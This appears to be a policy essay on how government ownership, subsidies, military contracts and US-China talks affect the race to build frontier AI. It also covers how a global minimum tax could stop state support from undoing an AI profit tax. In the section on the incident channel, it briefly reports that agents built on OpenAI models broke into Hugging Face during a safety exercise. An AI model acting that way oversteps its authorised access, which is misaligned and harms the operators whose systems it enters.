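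| State shareholder with votes | Vote on directors and major decisions | China's national AI fund, with about 0.2% of DeepSeek |
| National champion | Favour one company with chips, capital and contracts | G42 in Abu Dhabi, HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia |
| Government-run project | Choose the goals, staff and schedule | None at the frontier |

Customers and minority investors have little say over research. Anthropic kept growing after it refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Gulf funds seem to want ordinary profits. Voting rights give an investor more influence, but a holder of 0.2% of the votes cannot overrule a founder with a majority. The American government owns no shares in a frontier developer, though Senator Sanders's bill would give it half the votes in several.

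G42 and HUMAIN get advanced chips through deals between governments, but neither trains models that compete with the best American or Chinese ones. Abu Dhabi also has a government research centre, the Technology Innovation Institute, whose Falcon models are well behind the frontier. A secret government project is possible, but it would need so many advanced chips that rivals would probably notice.

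The evidence on racing therefore has to come from how governments treat private developers and from earlier technologies.

### Why a government might push harder

Taxing profits does not reduce the military and political power a government gains from being first. Suppose a developer can release a model now or test it for another month. Waiting takes two percentage points off its chance of beating a foreign rival and one point off the chance of a serious accident. Being first is worth $50 billion to the owners, and an accident would wipe out their $60 billion of shares. On average, waiting costs them $1 billion and saves them $600 million, so they release the model now.

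If a government ran the developer and valued the security advantage at another $200 billion, waiting would cost it $5 billion. But it would also count the harm an accident would do to everyone else, while private owners can lose no more than their shares. It would delay the release only if it expected an accident to do more than $500 billion of damage.

A permanent 20% tax on profit would cut the owners' prize to $40 billion and leave the government's at $200 billion. It would not make the owners more careful, because it would also cut their potential loss from an accident to $48 billion.

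The argument that states race harder therefore assumes that officials care a lot about winning and little about accidents. President Trump often talks that way. After his September 2026 summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Yet three months before the summit, his administration had asked OpenAI to hold back a new model.

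A state can also cover losses that private investors would not. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this the soft budget constraint. He had watched Hungary's state-owned companies lose money year after year and survive on subsidies, tax relief and easy credit. Managers who expected a rescue were less careful about costs and always wanted to invest more.

For example, a developer might need another $6 billion to finish a model that will bring in only $4 billion. Private investors would stop funding it, but a government that valued the prestige or security at more than $2 billion would pay to finish it.

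But covering losses does not reliably make developers faster. The companies Kornai studied were known for waste and shortages, not for leading the world in technology. Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu argued in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998) that officials who know they will struggle to stop a bad project screen proposals heavily at the start. This screening delays new work and rejects some good ideas. China's 130 similar language models and half-empty data centres also suggest that soft budgets can pay for a lot of activity without advancing the technology much.

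Private developers have also had soft budgets lately, since investors kept funding Anthropic while it was losing money. State backing would matter more in a slump, when private investors stopped covering losses but a government might continue to.

### Secrecy and a request for fewer refusals

Military work could also make developers less careful, because secrecy hides problems and the buyer may dislike safety limits. A disputed OpenAI contract illustrates both concerns. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because its developer trained it to decline requests of that kind.

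OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was only a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. Both sides also signed another document on 6 February 2026, which indicates that they had agreed to a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the signed version contained the clause, but hours later told it to disregard this while the Pentagon investigated.

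OpenAI may well be right about the final text, but somebody at the Pentagon wanted the clause, and the government's own lawyer could not reliably say whether it was in force. Outsiders have even less chance of finding out how a classified model behaves. Private developers also hide problems, but their commercial customers can complain in public. Secrecy does have one safety benefit, since well-guarded models are harder for rivals to steal and use to catch up.

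The request shows that a military buyer may push for looser limits on use, but wanting fewer refusals is different from wanting a more powerful model sooner. A general who needs help planning an attack may be happy with an old model, as long as it does what he asks. The request would be evidence of racing only if developers also shortened their testing to satisfy the buyer.

Commanders have their own reason to adopt AI quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. He warns that officers under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Unlike a company selling office software, an army that fears being slower than its enemy has a motive to use AI before it fully trusts it.

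### Private developers want more than profit

State-backed developers would have to race very hard to outdo private ones, because many founders have reasons other than money to be first. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI anyway. He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to the email, which later came out in their lawsuit. OpenAI began that December as a non-profit, so it had a motive to race before it had investors expecting a return.

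OpenAI's founders also saw the danger of racing. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building advanced AI first. Eight years later, the leading companies are still competing.

A tax on profits does little to weaken motives like these. Like a government, a founder who controls most of a company's votes, as Liang Wenfeng does at DeepSeek, can accept low returns in order to win. But such a founder will eventually run out of money, while a large state can keep taxing and borrowing.

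### Why a government might hold back

Governments can delay a product, as Washington did in June 2026. On the 26th, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only as a limited preview, which it says was at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies had access and that the government had approved them. OpenAI says only that it had shared their participation with the government.

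According to DW, officials worried that the models could find software weaknesses that foreign militaries or spies could exploit. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* quotes him as disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the models broadly on 9 July.

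The delay lasted 13 days, about 6% of the average seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones. It held up sales rather than research, so OpenAI's engineers could keep working on their next model. Officials had been seeing previews of GPT-5.6 for a month before the limited release. A government could even use such a delay to give its own agencies a head start.

It is unclear whether Washington could have insisted. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that companies needed no permission and decided for themselves when to release a model. An executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory federal licensing and instead offers a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. But Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned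 Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. Lutnick's department had also just used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to take a request seriously.

A government does not need to own or fund AI developers to restrain them. Washington delayed a private company in which it owned no shares, and it might have been less willing to delay a project of its own. A government's power to slow AI down comes mostly from laws, export controls and threats, which it can use on any developer within its reach.

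### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments can also negotiate with each other. An agreement among American companies to slow down might break antitrust law, and it would not bind Chinese developers or the Chinese army.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's (2026) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry also gave November for the next round, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

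The incident channel will need domestic preparation before it is much use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which are serious enough to tell the other side about. He suggests that one likely case is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Agents built with OpenAI's models had already got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise.

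On 19 November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". No written statement from the talks included the agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks due that month.

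So far the talks have produced promises about accidents and weapons, but no limit on the pace of development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

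Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be near the most the two countries can agree on. He argues, VOA reports, that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. That makes both sides reluctant to accept limits. He still expects talks to help each government understand the risks, which could make an accident less likely to turn into a conflict.

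### One Western project or several?

A government can also stop companies racing each other by merging them. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would take charge of some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He doubted that start-ups could protect their models from Chinese spies. He also argued that a lead of one or two years over China would make AI safer than a lead of a month or two, because the project would have time to stop and fix problems.

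In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental work. Congress would give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon would give the project's supplies its highest priority rating.

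The Commission's proposal makes most sense if Beijing is already running such a race. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. China's national AI fund is tiny compared with American data-centre spending. Bessent also says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can legally buy, as China tries to build up its own chip industry. He has an interest in playing down the effect of American chip sales. If he is right, state backing is holding Chinese developers back for now, because Beijing is putting independence in chips ahead of faster AI development.

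Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned against an American Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that China would sabotage a US project to build AI that could dominate the world, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres, and that the United States would do the same to China. They hoped that this threat, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would deter both governments from trying to build such AI.

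The threat of sabotage works only if each government recognises a dangerous project in time and believes that sabotage is less risky than waiting. Both conditions are doubtful. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running a model for customers, and bombing it could start a war. A threatened government might also hide its project or hurry to finish it.

The research group Forethought compared a single Western AGI project with several competing ones in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). A single project would end the race among Western developers, but it might also alarm China into racing harder. It could increase the Western lead by pooling chips, or reduce it by removing competition and adding bureaucracy. Forethought found the overall effect on racing unclear. It leaned against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power in a few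 hands, with no rival developer to check them.

If five equal developers merged, the new project would have five times as many chips as each had alone. With spending growing by 50% a year, one developer would need about four years to reach that level. A merged project that stopped serving customers could try to train a model years ahead of schedule, unless ideas or data held it back. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the project then uses its lead to proceed cautiously, because a merger meant to slow development would also give officials the means to go much faster.

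### Two nuclear precedents

The original Manhattan Project is a warning that governments may keep racing even when they have a lead. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb program, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues had never worked harder to speed things up than after the surrender.

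This is strong evidence that a state project can continue after the race that justified it has ended. By then the government had spent nearly $2 billion, and stopping would have left it with nothing to show Congress. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and officials had a new reason to hurry because they hoped the bomb would end the fighting sooner. An AI project in peacetime might slow down after its main rival dropped out, though its managers could also find another rival.

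Not every government raced, either. In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German research stayed small. Private companies worked hard on the American project without expecting to profit from it. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

The best counterexample is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, a bargain that only governments could have made. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building interceptors to shoot down nuclear missiles. Each could see that the other would respond by adding missiles to get past the interceptors, so both would spend heavily and end up no safer. They agreed to a limit of two defended sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site, and cut this to one site each in 1974. The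 limits lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Even then, the treaty restrained only one part of the arms race, and both sides kept adding warheads to their missiles throughout the 1970s. Interceptors were also easy to give up, because they were expensive and did not work well. The United States switched off its only interceptor site in 1976, within months of completing it. Bessent, by contrast, describes American leadership in AI as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that believes this will not give up that lead easily.

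Compliance would also be harder to check. Satellites could count missile sites and large radars, so each side could watch the other without sending inspectors. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. A treaty that limited the training of new models would need inspectors or some way to monitor the chips, and neither government has publicly offered the other that kind of access.

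President Johnson pressed the Soviet premier to limit missile defences in June 1967, but the two countries did not sign the missile treaty until May 1972. At that pace, the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to start in May 2026 would produce a treaty in 2031.

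## How could a tax be kept from being undone by state support?

A government can keep its own support from undoing a tax on AI profits if it treats that support as a refund of the tax, or pays for security and testing instead of extra computing capacity. It has much less control over what other governments spend, because the main international subsidy rules were written for trade in goods.

### Counting support as a refund

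The 15% global minimum tax already has rules about subsidies. It applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% on its profits in one country, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

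The form of state support greatly affects how much it lowers a corporate group's tax rate. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2023), guidance from the organisation that runs the negotiations, counts a grant as extra income. It treats a tax credit the same way if the government pays any unused part in cash within four years. Most other credits count as a cut in the tax paid, which lowers the group's tax rate much more than counting them as income would.

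Suppose the reference developer owes $3 billion under a 20% profit tax, and the government gives back $1 billion without taxing it:

| Form of the $1 billion | Profit counted | Tax counted | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, or credit payable in cash | $16 billion | $3 billion | 18.75% |
| Credit that can only reduce tax | $15 billion | $2 billion | 13.3% |

Only the second developer owes a top-up. The rules exempt profit equal to 5% of its payroll and equipment. The equipment alone exempts $3 billion, so the developer pays 1.67% of the other $12 billion, or $200 million. The government could return $5 billion through grants, more than the entire tax, before the rate fell below 15%, but only $750 million through ordinary credits. A government that wants to offset its own tax therefore has good reason to use grants.

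In January 2026 the countries behind the minimum tax relaxed its treatment of tax credits. Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), a group can count some credits as tax paid if the credits depend on its spending or its physical output. The usual limit is 5.5% of its payroll or of its yearly depreciation, whichever is larger. The reference developer's chips depreciate by $20 billion a year, so its limit would be at least $1.1 billion. A $1 billion credit for buying chips would count in full, and the developer's rate would go back to 20%. Baker McKenzie's *Pillar Two Side by Side Package Released* (2026) gives the American research credit as an example of one that benefits.

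The same package largely exempts American companies. It carries out a deal the G7 countries made in June 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). For financial years starting in 2026 or later, other countries can no longer collect a top-up on an American group's profits in the United States. Domestic top-up taxes still apply, so an American developer's subsidiary in the Gulf could owe one there. When the package came out, only the United States qualified for this exemption, according to RSM, an accounting network.

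To qualify, a country must have no material risk that its multinationals pay less than 15% on their domestic profits. The minimum tax treats postponed tax as already paid and now counts research credits up to the limit, so ITEP's figure of 4.9% for four large technology companies can be consistent with this requirement.

If Washington taxed AI developers and then gave the money back, other countries could therefore do little about it. Congress would have to write its own rule. It could subtract all support, including grants and credits, from the tax a developer has paid and require the remainder to be at least 15% of the developer's profit. The reference developer would pay at least $2.25 billion after support.

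Such a rule would be hard to apply to contracts and cheap loans, because officials would have to estimate what each was worth to the developer. It could also discourage investment. Hebous and Mengistu (2024), in *Efficient Economic Rent Taxation under a Global Minimum Corporate Tax*, show that a minimum tax can fall on the normal return even when a country's own tax exempts it. If the reference developer earned only its normal return of $6 billion, a rent tax would take nothing, but the global minimum tax would take 15% of $3 billion, or $450 million, reducing its return from 10% to 9.25%. Expensing does not trigger this top-up, because the rules treat it as a matter of timing. Hebous and Mengistu suggest letting companies deduct their investment from the profit subject to the minimum tax.

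The OECD is also working on guidance about when a benefit amounts to a refund of the minimum tax. It already denies the new treatment to credits that depend on a special deal between a company and a government. These rules come closest to stopping an offset directly, but the exemption for American groups limits their effect on frontier developers.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a higher global minimum tax rate for the most profitable companies, perhaps 25%. It acknowledges that tax experts will doubt whether countries could agree on this. Under a higher minimum, countries would still have an incentive to offset the tax with grants unless they changed how they count grants.

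### Paying for something other than capacity

A government can instead let support offset the tax but control what the money does. Suppose it collects $3 billion from the reference developer through the 20% profit tax, without expensing, and pays back $2 billion. The Treasury keeps $1 billion in every case, but the developer's incentives differ:

| What the $2 billion pays for | Owners' yearly loss | Next $100 of chips for its own models |
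|---|---|---|
| 10% off $20 billion of new chips | $1 billion | About $5 better off than with no tax or support |
| Security and testing it had already planned | $1 billion | About $5 worse off |
| Computing time for public researchers, at its usual prices | $2.5 billion | About $5 worse off |
| Security and testing it would not otherwise do | $3 billion | About $5 worse off |

The chip subsidy more than cancels the tax on new chips, so the developer builds faster than it would have with neither policy. If the money pays for additional testing instead, the tax still discourages new chips, and the developer's investment falls by the 2.5% to 7.5% estimated earlier. A government would prefer to fund testing if it is worried about the pace of AI, or chips if it is worried about falling behind China.

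Public access is harder to judge. The developer earns about $500 million on the $2 billion of computing time if it has spare chips, but otherwise it has to turn away customers or delay its own training. Outside researchers might use the time to find safety problems or make AI more capable, and their discoveries could help every developer.

The OECD guide described in Bloomberg Tax's *Expenditure-Based Investment Tax Breaks Have Merit, OECD Says* (2026) favours tax breaks based on what a company spends over those based on what it earns, because spending-based relief can be better value and income-based relief can encourage companies to shift profits. That is good advice for a government that wants more investment. For AI, the choice of which spending to relieve matters more, since relief for chips will speed up development more than relief for profits. The new minimum-tax rules accept relief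 for any type of spending, so a credit for security work would qualify just as a credit for chips does.

Officials would need to check that developers met conditions like these. A developer could classify ordinary engineers as security staff, much as Meta is claiming the research credit for data-centre equipment. It might also use the grant for security it had already planned and spend the savings on chips. Officials would need a record of what it spent on security before the support began, though that would not show what it had intended to spend next.

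A law could require the testing and make developers pay for it. This would cost the government less and would cover developers that do not want state support. Government funding makes more sense for work beyond the legal minimum, or for small developers that could not afford the testing. But a developer that depends on this funding may find it hard to refuse later conditions, such as the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses".

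Congress might find it easier to pass the tax than the conditions. Faivre and Cen point out that a procedure for budget laws lets the Senate pass taxes by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Detailed testing rules are mainly regulation, so they probably wouldn't qualify for this procedure. Trump could veto either bill.

### Recovering part of the gains

The government could also pay support now and take some of it back if the developer does well. It might do this through warrants, a share of profits, or contracts whose price it can renegotiate.

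Suppose the government gives a developer $2 billion and receives warrants to buy 20 million shares at today's price of $100. If the price reaches $200, the warrants are worth $2 billion and the government has recovered its money. If the price falls, the government gets nothing. For a listed company, officials need little more than the share price to value the warrants, so the developer cannot avoid paying by moving costs around in its accounts. The contract would still have to protect the government if the company split its shares or paid a very large dividend.

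Warrants also give the government a reason to want a high share price until it sells them. Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies rarely pay dividends, so a government that owns their shares may have to sell them to raise any revenue. Selling the warrants on a fixed date would raise the money and end the conflict of interest.

Profit-sharing can apply to a single project. The Commerce Department's 2023 terms for large chip-factory grants required companies whose returns greatly exceeded their forecasts to share some of the excess, up to 75% of the grant. A similar rule for an AI data centre might give the government half of any profit above the forecast. If the developer forecast $1 billion a year and earned $1.8 billion, it would owe $400 million. But if it charged the data centre an extra $500 million for head-office services, the reported profit would fall to $1.3 billion and the payment to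 $150 million. The developer could also forecast low profits to make the deal look necessary, but it would then owe more later.

Under contract repricing, officials reopen a contract's price once they know its costs, as they did in wartime renegotiation. With frontier AI, it is hard to divide those costs between government and other uses. If a $10 billion training run produces a model that the government uses for 5% of its work, a fair share of the cost is $500 million. A developer that assigned 10% to the government would overstate the contract's cost by $500 million and hide that much profit.

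To catch this, the government would need records of the full cost of training, how much computing each customer used, and what the developer's subsidiaries charged one another, along with the original forecasts. The Pentagon's fixed-amount prototype agreements may not give it a right to all of this, so it would have to ask for that right before signing. Even with good information, it should probably let the developer keep some of any saving, because a company that has to hand back every dollar it saves has no reason to cut costs.

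Recovering money from the winners is fairer if the government also supported the losers. If it gave each of the five start-ups in the earlier example $20 and later took a fifth of the winner's payoff, the effect would be the same as a tax with expensing and full refunds for losses. Congress would not, however, have to pay refunds through the tax system.

### Where the revenue goes

A government that spends AI tax revenue every year has a reason to keep AI profits high. Avi-Yonah quotes Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who see an advantage in a tax paid in shares because it aligns the Treasury with investors who want to preserve the value of their shares. That would help the Treasury catch a company that hid its profits. But the Treasury would also share the investors' interest in weaker safety rules and new subsidies.

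Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the chip-subsidy programme under President Biden, raised this problem about the government's stake in Intel. Avi-Yonah quotes them asking whether officials would set chip policy "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders". The Sanders fund would create the same problem on a much larger scale.

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the industry would give AI oversight a steady source of money, but revenue from a tax on profits would vary with those profits. Suppose a safety regulator received a tenth of the reference developer's $3 billion tax. If the regulator delayed a model and the developer's profit fell by 20%, the regulator would lose $60 million of its $300 million budget. Congress could avoid this by giving the regulator a fixed amount and putting any remaining revenue into the general budget, where AI money would be a small part of the total.

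However, a later Congress could then spend the money on its own AI project. A fund that invests widely outside AI would keep the money away from developers and reduce the government's dependence on them. Norway saves its oil revenue in a fund that invests only abroad, and governments are supposed to spend no more than the fund's expected return over time. Yet Norway offered its oil companies generous tax relief in 2020, when jobs and investment were at risk. Saving the revenue therefore removes only one of the reasons to protect an industry.

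### Limits between countries

Even if one government followed all these rules, another could subsidise its own developers more. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says that countries agreed on limits to subsidies through the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 because subsidies can lead other countries to retaliate. The European Union has stricter subsidy rules for its members.

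The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* defines subsidies broadly to include grants, loans, share purchases, loan guarantees and uncollected tax, as long as the support benefits the recipient. According to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, other countries can act only against "specific" subsidies, which go to one company or a special group of companies. They could therefore act against a grant to one AI developer, but usually not against a general research deduction.

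The main difficulty is that the WTO's subsidy agreement covers only goods. An importing country can put an extra duty on subsidised chips or servers that harm its own industry, but a foreign model used over the internet doesn't pass through customs. The WTO's separate agreement on services requires members to negotiate about subsidies but sets no comparable limits.

Sovereign funds also fit the rules poorly. If MGX pays the same price for Anthropic's shares as private investors do, Anthropic receives no benefit, so there is no subsidy. If it overpays, someone would have to show by how much and prove that MGX was acting as a public body. The rules mainly concern governments that help producers in their own territory, whereas Abu Dhabi would be helping a company in California.

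Defence contracts are even harder to limit. The WTO's definition of a subsidy includes government purchases of goods but does not mention purchases of services, and the Pentagon buys most of its AI as a service. WTO members can also invoke an exception for essential security interests, and no government will let a rival inspect its classified contracts.

A more realistic start would be an agreement to publish comparable figures, with different gaps to fill in each place:

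| Government | What it would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| United States | Actual payments under Pentagon agreements, federal and state tax relief for each developer, and the terms of its loans, guarantees and share deals |
| China | Money its guidance funds have spent, direct and indirect state stakes, compute vouchers, electricity discounts, and any duty to use Chinese chips |
| Gulf states | How much each fund invested and at what price, where the fund's money came from, what state-funded data centres charge for computing, and any investments promised in return for chips |

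Each government would have reasons to refuse to disclose its support. The Pentagon would not want to reveal what it is buying, China might expose companies to American sanctions, and the Gulf funds would give up a bargaining advantage. Governments could instead publish yearly totals for each type of support and omit the details of individual contracts. But a total that left out secret spending would be easy to manipulate, and nobody outside the government could check it.

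Disclosure could also make a race worse if one government learned that it was far behind and decided to catch up. But the larger risk at present may be that governments overestimate each other's spending. American officials who see 7.7 trillion yuan of pledges to Chinese guidance funds, or Chinese officials who see the $500 billion Stargate project announced at the White House, could easily mistake those totals for state spending on frontier AI.
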